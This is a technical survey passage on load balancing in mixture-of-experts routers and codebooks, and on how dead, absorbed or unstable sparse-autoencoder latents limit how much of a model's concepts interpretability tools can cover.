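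The share $f_i$ comes from a hard selection, so training treats it as a constant and the gradient flows only through $P_i$. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write this gradient out. For one token $x$ in a batch of $n$, the score of expert $j$ gets

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{bal}}}{\partial s_j(x)} = \frac{\alpha N}{n}\; p_j(x) \Big( f_j - \sum_i p_i(x)\, f_i \Big)$$

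The bracket compares the load of expert $j$ with the average load, weighted by the router's probabilities for this token. Gradient descent lowers the scores of experts whose load is above that average and raises the others, including those the layer did not select. If four experts have loads of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% and equal probabilities on a token, the average is 25% and gradient descent raises the idle expert's score the most.

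The factor $p_j(x)$ weakens the push when the idle expert's probability is low, which is when the push is most needed. If that probability is 0.001 and the other three experts share the rest equally, the push is about 190 times weaker than if all four were equally probable. Sha blamed this effect for the layers that stayed stuck on one expert.

A strong balancing loss can also hurt the model's main task. Wang, Gao and colleagues varied the loss's weight $\alpha$ in a language model with a billion parameters. Large values noticeably worsened the model's predictions, while small ones left the load very uneven. They compromised on 0.001, a tenth of the value in *Switch Transformers*. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) attributes the harm to gradients from the balancing loss that conflict with specialization.

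*Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) reports that the balancing loss cut the imbalance between experts from around 10% to less than 0.4%, but concludes that tokens were still going to experts essentially at random.

### Raising the scores of underused experts

Wang, Gao and colleagues replace the loss with a bias $b_i$ for each expert. The layer selects the $k$ experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$, but weights their outputs by the original scores $s_i$. After each batch, the bias changes by a fixed step $u$:

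$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\overline{\text{Load}} - \text{Load}_i\big)$$

As an illustration, suppose that a layer has four experts, A to D, and selects one per token. Each batch contains the same eight tokens, two of each kind, and the router's scores stay fixed:

| Kind of token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
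| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Expert A has the highest score on every token. With a large step of $u = 0.1$, the biases and loads develop as follows:

| Batch | Biases of A, B, C, D | Tokens to A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 6, 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

After the first batch, A has more than its fair share of two tokens and the others have less. After the second, B has exactly its share, so its bias does not change. From the third batch on, the load is even and the biases stay the same. At the usual step of 0.001, the same correction would take about 175 updates.

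Since the bias needs no gradient, the rule can reach units that starvation has cut off. The size of its effect is less certain. In the example, tokens of kind 4 go to D, but D's output gets a weight of only 0.35. The gradient of an expert's parameters is proportional to that weight, so an expert that depends on its bias for tokens may learn slowly from them. (This is an inference from the layer's formula.)

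In experiments by Wang, Gao and colleagues, the rule lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in the one-billion-parameter model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the three-billion-parameter model, where MaxVio fell from 0.52 to 0.04. With a softmax router, perplexity barely improved (from 9.604 to 9.599), although the load was far more even. A variant whose step grows with the size of the imbalance gave slightly better balance but no better predictions. The rule's main benefit is therefore better balance with little or no loss of quality.

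### DeSieno's conscience mechanism

A similar bias appeared in competitive learning decades earlier. DeSieno (1988), in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, subtracted a bias from each unit's squared distance to the input, so that units that rarely won could win from further away. In the form that Wang (2000), in *Balancing the competition*, a university lecture note, gives for a similar bias, it is

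$$b_i = C\Big(\frac{1}{N} - p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of contests that unit $i$ wins and $C$ is a constant. DeSieno tested the mechanism with 15 units and one-dimensional inputs concentrated near zero. Ordinary competitive learning had not spread the units correctly after 32,000 inputs, whereas 3,200 were enough with the bias. In another test, the data had a gap between 0.2 and 0.4. Without the bias only one unit crossed the gap, and it then won every input on the far side.

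DeSieno's bias depends on the current imbalance in the wins that units would have had without it, so it shrinks toward zero as the units move toward the data and start winning their share on their own. The bias of Wang, Gao and colleagues adds up past imbalances and has no tendency to shrink. In the worked example, it stays at 0.2 for D indefinitely, and nothing in the rule makes the router's own scores agree with the balanced assignment.

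### Assigning tokens in equal shares

Assignment methods guarantee balance during training instead of encouraging it. BASE layers assign each token to one expert and each expert the same number of tokens, using the assignment with the highest total score. Suppose token 1 scores 5 with the first of two experts and 4 with the second, while token 2 scores 4 and 1. Both tokens score higher with the first expert. The best balanced assignment sends token 2 to the first expert and token 1 to the second, for a total of 8, because moving to the second expert lowers token 1's score by only 1 but would lower token 2's by 3.

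Lewis and colleagues find the assignment with an auction algorithm, which subtracts more from an expert's scores as demand for it rises, much like a negative bias. With 128 processors and the same training time, BASE layers predicted text about as well as an ordinary layer with two experts per token, and better than a Switch layer. The comparison isn't exact, because the BASE model had fewer parameters in total but more shared ones. After training, each token simply goes to its highest-scoring expert.

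*Expert choice*, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (2022), lets experts choose tokens rather than the reverse. Each expert takes the $c$ tokens with the highest scores for it, so all experts process the same number of tokens. Training converged more than twice as fast as with two earlier routers. But the number of experts per token varies, and *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes that several experts commonly take the same token while other tokens get none. In *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Liu, Han and colleagues describe token choice and expert choice as each fixing one kind of balance, and they use a loss that encourages both kinds.

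Expert choice has a more serious problem in models that predict one token after another. Whether an expert takes a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, including later ones in the same text. Wang, Gao and colleagues show that this could leak information about the tokens the model is supposed to predict. With nine layers, 16 experts and two experts per token on average, the assignments can carry more than 50 bits per token, while identifying one of 32,000 possible next tokens takes only 15. When they made experts choose within stretches of 512 tokens, training loss fell abnormally, by about 10%, and shuffling the tokens before the experts chose removed the drop.

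Li, Rothermel and colleagues rejected expert choice because of this leak and because the method leaves some tokens unprocessed. The leak doesn't matter in models that generate many positions together, and *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses expert choice in one such family.

Hardware needs an even load across processors, which is a weaker requirement than equal use of every expert. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) notes that builders can also copy busy experts or move them between processors without changing the routing. Other builders divide the experts into groups, one per processor, and select the same number from each group. According to *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026), the groups then receive similar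 tokens and may learn the same functions. The method proposed there spreads weight evenly across groups but concentrates it on fewer experts for each token. A 7-billion-parameter model using this method reached 5.6% lower perplexity than the comparable OLMoE, with better balance.

### What a router learns from its tokens

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva looked at what balancing does to the router itself. Their starting point is that a router row and its expert learn along the same directions. Let $w_{i,m}$ be row $m$ of one of the matrices that expert $i$ applies to its input. When the layer sends token $x$ to that expert, the gradients are

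$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = a_i\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i,m}} = c_{i,m}\, x$$

where $a_i$ and $c_{i,m}$ are single numbers. Both vectors therefore build up weighted sums of the same tokens. If the layer does not select the expert, both gradients are zero.

A token with a high router score should then produce a strong response inside the expert. Ahrac and colleagues confirmed this on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in three released models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also removed the router row's direction from the inputs of OLMoE's selected experts, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction did. The expert evidently uses information that lies along the router row's direction.

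The balancing loss disturbs this pattern because it gives every router row a gradient from every token. To measure the effect, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with the balancing loss and one with the bias rule. Each had 64 experts per layer, six of them selected per token, and trained on about 50 billion tokens. They then computed the average cosine similarity between router rows:

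| Layer | Balancing loss | Bias rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Last | 0.57 | 0.13 |

With the loss, the rows were nearly three times more alike. Ahrac and colleagues propose that all rows absorb the average token vector, so the experts' scores differ less.

The gradient formula above doesn't fully support that explanation. For any token, the balancing gradients of all the scores add up to zero, so under plain gradient descent the loss can't push every row in the same direction. Adam's rescaling could make such a push possible. The z-loss is another possible cause, because the model with the balancing loss also used it and it can push all scores up or down together.

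Similar rows don't necessarily make a worse router either, because adding the same vector to every row changes all the experts' scores equally and so leaves the choice of experts unchanged. For example, two perpendicular rows of length 1 have a similarity of zero. Adding a vector of length 1.3, perpendicular to both, to each row raises their similarity to 0.63 without changing the difference between their scores. Subtracting the average row before measuring similarity would show how much the rows still differ in ways that affect the choice of experts.

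Ahrac and colleagues used their running-average router to test how much of a router's job consists of summarizing its tokens. After each batch, the average $c_i$ for expert $i$ changes as follows:

$$c_i \leftarrow 0.99\, c_i + 0.01\, \bar{x}_i$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean of the tokens that the expert received in the current batch. The layer adds a bias to each expert's cosine similarity, following the rule of Wang, Gao and colleagues. With the bias, this codebook-like router closely resembles DeSieno's conscience mechanism and has no trained parameters.

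| Router | Perplexity in training | Perplexity on held-out web text | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, balancing loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 0.526 |
| Learned, bias rule and a loss within each text | 15.03 | 20.44 | 0.102 |
| Learned, bias rule | 15.01 | 20.40 | 0.084 |
| Running averages, bias rule | 15.40 | 21.01 | 0.037 |

The running averages gave the most even load, and training perplexity was only 2.6% higher than with the best learned router. The extra error was largest when the next token was rare and when the sixth and seventh experts had almost equal scores. An average describes typical tokens well, but not unusual tokens or tokens that fall between two groups.

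In the table, router rows were far more alike with the balancing loss than with the bias rule, but perplexity was only about 0.5% higher. All four results come from one model size, so larger models may differ.

### Equal load does not find the best expert

Neither the balancing loss nor the bias rule depends on how well an expert would have handled a token. Yoon and colleagues show this for the loss, whose gradient contains loads and router probabilities but no expert outputs. The bias rule uses only token counts. Balancing can therefore send some tokens to an idle expert, but it can't select the tokens that expert would handle best.

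Yoon and colleagues tested how well a trained router chooses experts, using Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they tried 32 other sets of eight experts in place of the eight the router chose in the last layer, and recorded the probability of the correct next token. On most tokens, the choice made little difference. On the 6.9% where the alternatives gave the correct token an average probability of at most 50%, the router's choice gave 40.2% and the best set gave 60.6%. The router's choice was the best of the 33 on 0.8% of these tokens, less than the 3% expected by chance.

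The 20-point gap overstates what a better router could gain, because when the best of 33 sets is picked after seeing the answer, some of its advantage is luck. On the same tokens, the router's choice was among the top ten in 36.7% of cases, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. Retraining only the last layer's router on such comparisons slightly improved results on competition problems for two models, so at least some of the gap is real.

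A large bias can also override the router's scores on most tokens. In Kimi-K3, an open-weight language model, Jin and colleagues found layers where the bias displaced the router's highest-scoring expert for more than 70% of tokens. It occasionally promoted experts ranked below 400th by the router's scores.

This may be less severe than it looks, because the bias may only cancel the constant advantage that some experts get from the direction all tokens share. It is a real distortion if the bias overrides differences that depend on the token. One could tell the two apart by subtracting each expert's average score and recounting how often the bias changes the first choice.

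### Entropy penalties and transport for codebooks

Codebooks have their own versions of both approaches. An *entropy penalty*, such as the one in LFQ, starts from soft probabilities $p(\cdot \mid z)$ of each code for an encoder output $z$, and adds the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{ent}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[H(p(\cdot \mid z))\big]}_{\text{uncertainty per input}} - \underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_z[p(\cdot \mid z)]\big)}_{\text{spread of average use}}$$

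where $H$ is the Shannon entropy. The first term rewards a clear choice for each input, and the second rewards equal use overall. With four codes, the loss is −1.39 if every input clearly belongs to one code and all codes are equally frequent. It is zero if one code takes everything, and also zero if every input is equally likely to go to any code. The balancing loss for experts doesn't make this last distinction, since it equals $\alpha$ both for a router that sorts tokens clearly and evenly and for one that gives all experts the same probability.

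*Optimal-transport assignment* is a soft version of the method in BASE layers. It finds assignment weights $Q$ that match inputs to high-scoring codes while giving each code the same total weight. The standard solution, Sinkhorn's algorithm, exponentiates every score, then alternately rescales the rows (inputs) and columns (codes) until all the totals are right.

Suppose the exponentials are 9 and 1 for the first input and 4 and 1 for the second. Without balancing, the first code would get 90% of the first input and 80% of the second. The algorithm changes these shares to 60% and 40%, so both codes are used equally, but the first code still gets more of the first input than of the second. The result would be the same if the first code's exponentials were ten times as large for both inputs. Multiplying a column by a constant is the same as adding a bias to that code's score, so transport computes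 in one batch what the bias rule approaches over many batches. It should therefore also bring in codes that start far from the data, though this is an inference.

Equal use is a reasonable target for a codebook when the encoder's outputs spread over many dimensions. In classical quantization theory, when codes are numerous and placed to minimize squared error, how often a code is used is proportional to the local density of the data raised to the power $2/(d+2)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If one region is 100 times denser than another, each of its codes should be used about 22 times as often in one dimension, but 1.7 times as often in 16. The ratio is about 4.6 for codebooks that have collapsed to four dimensions.

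Equal use is a poor target when some inputs recur almost unchanged, like silence in speech. Suppose half of the encoder outputs are identical and the other half are spread evenly from 0 to 1, far from the repeated value. With four codes, equal use puts two on the repeated value, where the second adds nothing. Giving that value one code and the rest three reduces the mean squared error from 0.0104 to 0.0046.

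### Why equal use suits a dictionary poorly

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) brought expert choice to SAEs. In a *Feature Choice* SAE, each latent $i$ activates on the $m_i$ tokens in a batch that score highest for it. In the simplest version, $m_i$ is the same for every latent.

Concepts don't occur equally often, however. Ayonrinde used batches of 1,536 tokens and an average activation rate of 0.8%, so an equal quota is about 12 tokens per latent. If commas make up 4% of the text, five latents have to share them. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has to activate about 800 times per occurrence, nearly always on unrelated tokens. Experts have more freedom because they don't each have to represent one concept. Several can share a common kind of token, and one can handle many rare kinds.

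Ayonrinde therefore let the quotas follow the frequencies seen in the SAEs of Gao and colleagues, which fit a version of Zipf's law, the pattern that word frequencies follow:

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $i$ is the latent's frequency rank, and for GPT-2 $\alpha$ was about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8. This let the SAE preserve more than 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas did. This result is the most direct evidence that equal use is the wrong target for latents.

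Ayonrinde reports no dead latents in Feature Choice SAEs, even with 34 million latents. The method guarantees this by giving each latent a quota of tokens per batch on which it must activate, whether or not its concept is present. With 6,144 latents, the published settings imply quotas from about 1,440 tokens per batch for the most frequent latent to about two for the rarest. Even the rarest latent therefore activates about once in 800 tokens, which is far too often for a really rare concept. The quotas also follow a curve fitted to earlier SAEs, so if some latents in those SAEs were rare because they had been starved, the quotas may preserve that rarity.

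The method also has a preventive loss for the stage of training before the quotas apply. This loss extends AuxK to "dying" latents, which are among the rarest 25% and activate less than 60% as often as the curve predicts.

A minimum rate of use would suit a dictionary better than any fixed share. One could raise a latent's bias only while it has been inactive for at least, say, 10 million tokens. Unlike AuxK, this would reach latents whose scores are negative on every input, because the bias would rise without a gradient until it cancelled the constant shift $w_i \cdot \mu$. The step would have to match the scale of the scores, since 0.001 would be far too small for AlphaFold3's very large activations. This is a proposal based on the bias rule for experts, and it is not known whether the revived latents would learn real concepts.

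## What collapse means for interpretability coverage

Researchers often treat an SAE's latents as a list of what a model represents. *Coverage* is the share of the model's concepts that the list includes, and it matters most when someone wants to show that a concept is absent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code. If no latent for one of these concepts activates on a text, either the model isn't representing the concept or the SAE has no working latent for it.

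Dead, dense and redundant latents limit interpretability coverage in different ways. A concept may have no latent because the latent that could have represented it is dead. A dense latent is active on so many inputs that its activation reveals little about any one of them. Redundant latents increase the number of latents without adding concepts.

### Three measures that can disagree

Nobody has a complete list of a large model's concepts, so researchers instead measure the number of live latents, the share of concepts on an outside list that have a latent, and the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains.

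As an illustration, suppose a model represents 51 independent concepts along perpendicular directions. One common concept accounts for 50% of the variance and each of 50 rare ones for 1%. Four SAEs with 50 latents each could then give these results:

| What the latents represent | Live latents | Concepts recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 split the common concept | 50 | 1 | 50% |
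| Each represents one rare concept | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| One represents the common concept, 49 are dead | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One represents a rare concept, 49 are dead | 1 | 1 | 1% |

The first two SAEs differ only in the concepts they recover, the first and third only in live latents, and the last two only in variance explained, so no two of these measures determine the third.

An outside list of concepts can also include some that the model doesn't represent. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network to store 32 concepts in eight dimensions, and the network dropped the ten least important, so no SAE could recover them from its activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that some concepts need several coordinates rather than a single direction, and that recovery can be measured directly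 only on synthetic data with a known dictionary.

### Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

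The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. To test its coverage, the researchers gave the model the name of a concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each, and a person judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept. The model could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had a latent for only about 60% of them.

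Whether a concept had a latent correlated closely with how often it occurred in text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, Templeton and colleagues estimated the frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent. In all three SAEs, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which for the largest SAE is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If all its latents had been alive and the pattern had held, the threshold would have been nearly three times lower. But this is only a correlation, and extra live latents might have split concepts the SAE already covered instead of covering new ones. Both happened in the larger SAEs. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE became eleven in the largest, while latents about earthquakes appeared only in the two larger SAEs.

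A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" could together identify New York City, but a researcher looking for a New York City latent would not find one.

Some of the 22 million latents counted as dead could also detect very rare concepts, since a latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of never firing in the sample.

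### How rare can a concept be?

The number of live latents sets one limit on how rare a concept can be and still get a latent. The amount of training data sets another, because a latent can't learn a concept from too few examples. If a latent needs at least $m$ occurrences, and the SAE has $n_{\text{live}}$ live latents and trains on $T$ tokens, the lowest frequency it can cover is roughly

$$p_{\min} \approx \max\Big(\frac{1}{n_{\text{live}}},\; \frac{m}{T}\Big)$$

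The first term comes from the pattern Templeton and colleagues found, and the second from their suggestion that each latent needs a fixed number of examples. Combining the two is an inference. The value of $m$ is unknown, so the example below assumes 1,000.

An SAE with 12 million live latents is large enough to represent a concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens, since that frequency is above 1 in 12 million. But a training set of 1 billion tokens contains the concept only about 200 times, so the SAE probably won't learn a latent for it. With that much data, the rarest concept the SAE could learn occurs once in a million tokens, or about 1,000 times in the training set. With 40 billion tokens, the amount Gao and colleagues used for their largest SAE, the rarer concept would occur about 8,000 times, and the number of live latents would limit coverage more than the amount of data.

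The language model may represent such a concept well. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens, the concept appeared about 2 million times in its training data. The SAE misses the concept because it trained on a much smaller sample.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that the latent matched to "purple underparts" retrieved four bird photographs, none of which showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the small number of such birds in the data.

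### What larger dictionaries could recover

An SAE's reconstruction error might consist of concepts that a larger dictionary would find, or of something that no dictionary of this kind can represent. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two by asking how much of the error is a linear function of the activation. If an SAE has no latent for a direction $d$ of length 1, its error contains $(d \cdot x)\,d$, which is linear in $x$. They therefore fitted a matrix $B$ so that

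$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

and called whatever $\hat{x} + Bx$ still failed to explain the nonlinear error. Overall, about half of the error vector was linearly predictable, although the share ranged from 15 to 72% across SAEs.

For SAEs with about 60 active latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of unexplained variance as a function of the number of latents $W$:

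$$0.186 + 2.708\, W^{-0.317}$$

The nonlinear part stayed close to 0.122 at every size. The fitted curve gives this breakdown, as percentages of total variance:

| Latents | Recoverable with more latents | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.6% |

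If the trend continues, about 85% of what the million-latent SAE leaves unexplained would remain no matter how many latents were added. Reducing the recoverable part to 1% would take about 47 million latents.

The nonlinear error seems to contain more than concepts the SAE has no latents for. An SAE trained on this error reconstructed it less well, and learned less interpretable latents, than one trained on the linear error. The nonlinear error still raised the language model's prediction loss in proportion to its size. A better search for the active latents reduced the nonlinear error only slightly.

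But the remaining 3.3% of the variance could still contain many concepts. Suppose the concept from the previous example makes up a tenth of the activation's squared length whenever it occurs. It then contributes about one part in 50 million to the total variance, so 3.3% has room for more than 1.5 million such concepts. Explained variance is therefore almost useless for judging the coverage of rare concepts.

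### Live latents that miss cases

Even when a concept has a live latent, it may not activate every time the concept occurs. In *feature absorption*, a general latent stops activating on cases that a more specific latent covers. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops activating on dates once dates have their own latent.

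The sparsity penalty in an SAE favors combining features that occur together into one latent. Suppose the model represents "number" by a direction $p$ and "date" by a perpendicular direction $c$, both of length 1, so that a date has the activation $p + c$. If separate latents for $p$ and $c$ are both active with strength 1, the L1 penalty applies to a total activation of 2. One latent with the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A TopK SAE limits how many latents can be active at once, so using one instead of two leaves room for another.

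A researcher who checks only the texts that activate the number latent won't notice that it misses dates, because all of those texts contain numbers. If dates make up 30% of numbers, the latent has perfect precision and 70% recall, for an F1 score of 0.82. That would pass the 0.7 threshold Simon and colleagues used to count a concept as recovered. Missing latents and missed cases also reduce coverage together. If 60% of concepts have a latent and each latent catches 70% of its cases, an average occurrence of a concept has a 42% chance of activating the right latent.

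According to Bal, changing an SAE's size or sparsity does not remove absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones, reduce it substantially.

Bal's toy experiments showed another way a latent can fail to detect its concept. For each of the 22 concepts that the network kept, a well-trained SAE had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to the concept's direction. But two of the matched latents never activated when their concept was present. The network had stored each of these two concepts in the opposite direction to another concept, and the SAE had learned only one latent for each opposing pair. Because a latent's activation can't be negative, each latent responded to only one concept in its pair. Pushing the network's activations backward along the latent's direction still produced the missing concept, so the latent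 could be used to steer toward that concept but not to detect it.

Bal repeated the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts and a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched latents never activated for its concept. These numbers are weak evidence of poor coverage, because Bal estimated each concept's direction from only 16 prompts, and a poor estimate can also prevent a match.

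Latents can also become inactive when the context changes. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added up to five adjectives to a noun and recorded which of its original latents were still active on the noun. The active set changed far more than the meaning did, although a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel and should keep its shovel latents. In a TopK SAE, some loss is unavoidable when new latents become active, because the number of active latents is fixed. In other SAEs, the language model itself may represent the noun differently in the new phrase, so the loss isn't necessarily a failure of the SAE.

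Synthetic data removes that uncertainty. In the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was available in the activations. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

That average overstates coverage in one respect. It covers only latents, each scored on its best-matching feature, so features without a latent don't lower it. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so they could represent at most a quarter of the features one-to-one. An average over all the features would be much lower.

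### SAEs that learn different latents

If an SAE's latents were a complete list of the model's features, training again from a different random seed should produce nearly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them across seeds. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

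To study latents that don't return, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and the same data order. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

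The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Together, however, the unstable latents covered nearly the same subspace in every SAE. A synthetic test with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, suggests an explanation. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. They also found the plane but divided it differently from seed to seed, so latents for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

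A concept can be missing from an SAE's list of features even if the SAE covers the space where the concept lies. Training several SAEs with different seeds helps if each has an independent chance of finding the concept. If that chance is 25%, at least one of four SAEs would find it 68% of the time, but a researcher would have four lists to interpret.

Training methods can also be designed to learn the same directions across seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that a sparse-coding method found about 9,000 consistent directions in the image model CLIP, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. In a language model, the ReLU SAE had one latent for baseball, while the sparse-coding method had separate directions for team names, pitching and field positions. But agreement across seeds doesn't guarantee coverage. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable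 latents, yet it explained less variance than a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents.

### Lost coverage or spare room?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe dead latents as wasted capacity. The link between live latents and rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet supports this description, as does the experiment on ESM3 in which centering revived latents and recovered more biological concepts. In both cases, the activations contained more concepts than the SAE had found.

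An SAE may instead leave latents unused once it has found the useful directions, though this is an inference from results on related questions. Latents revived by AuxK added little in experiments by Wang, Ge and colleagues and by Bouchacourt and Brison. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied were alive, but their small effect suggests that the last latents an SAE learns may add little.

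The two sides mostly rely on different measures. Reconstruction error, prediction loss and average search quality weight each concept by how often it occurs, so a latent for a very rare concept looks worthless. Counts of recovered concepts weight rare and common concepts equally. Someone who wants accurate reconstructions can therefore see a dead latent as spare capacity, while someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour can see it as lost coverage.

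What dead latents imply about coverage depends on why they died. A constant offset in the activations kills latents before they have learned anything, so those deaths aren't evidence that other latents already cover the useful directions. For latents that die later in training, researchers could revive them and test whether they capture any of a list of rare concepts that the SAE had missed. If the revived latents only split concepts that already had a latent, the dead ones were spare capacity.

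### What unused codes hide

Codebooks can also serve as interpretability tools. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman fine-tuned language models with a codebook at each layer, so that every hidden state became the sum of a few codes. They found codes for concepts such as months of the year, and could change the topic of a model's output by activating the corresponding codes.

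Unused codes cause a different problem here than dead latents do in an SAE. An SAE usually only observes the model, so a concept without a latent remains in the model, unseen. In a codebook model, later computation receives only the codes, and a distinction that no combination of codes can express is lost to the model as well. The researcher sees everything that passes through the codebook, but the model is no longer quite the original one. (This comparison is an inference from the two designs.)

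Suppose a layer picks one of 1,024 codes and only 64 are in use. Each choice can then carry at most 6 bits instead of 10. Concepts that once had distinct hidden states must share codes, so either a code has several meanings or the model stops distinguishing between those concepts. Codes that vary in only a few dimensions can cause the same loss even if all are in use.

Average performance may not reveal the damage. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens and losing it raises the prediction loss by 5 on each occurrence, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. Researchers would need to directly compare the original and modified models on rare concepts.

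### Can experts serve as units of explanation?

Experts are part of the model, so a researcher can observe directly which ones a token uses. An idle expert doesn't reduce coverage, because it does no computation. But a list of active experts is a useful explanation only if each expert has a recognizable role.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that models tend to use different experts for texts from different domains. On finer questions, they describe three cases where expert use has no clear interpretation.

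Researchers compared expert use on solutions that 60 language models wrote to 30 competition math problems. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the load. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. This measure may be too coarse to show much, because two random sets that each contain three quarters of all experts would also overlap by 60%.

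Each pair of prompts covered different concepts in the same style, the same concept in plain and mathematical language, or solutions in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. During generation, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which pairs would diverge.

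In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an unrelated passage about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using a single paragraph, raised the prediction loss on prompts by less than 10%. The removed experts mattered much more when the text included the model's answers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the later layers were already preparing the fixed opening of the model's replies, since another model without that format showed no comparable effect.

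These cases are evidence against labels such as "the geometry expert". Very different tokens can be routed to the same experts, so the choice of experts doesn't show which concept is present. Even a clear pattern of use may explain little, because some frequently used experts have almost no effect on the output. Training a dictionary for each expert, as Bistras and Johnson did, seems more promising, because we can then use the expert only to narrow the search and identify the concepts from the latents.

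### What a coverage claim should report

A claim that an SAE covers a model's concepts needs at least five results, each with enough detail for others to compare it:

| Result | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Dead rate | The number of tokens in the window, and the rate in a window ten times as long |
| Frequency distribution | How many latents fire at each rate, including dense and nearly dead ones |
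| Concept recall | A list chosen in advance, each concept's frequency, and the share of its occurrences that activate the matched latent |
| Unexplained error | The share of variance, divided into linear and nonlinear parts |
| Agreement across seeds | The number of seeds, the similarity threshold, and whether unmatched latents cover the same subspace |

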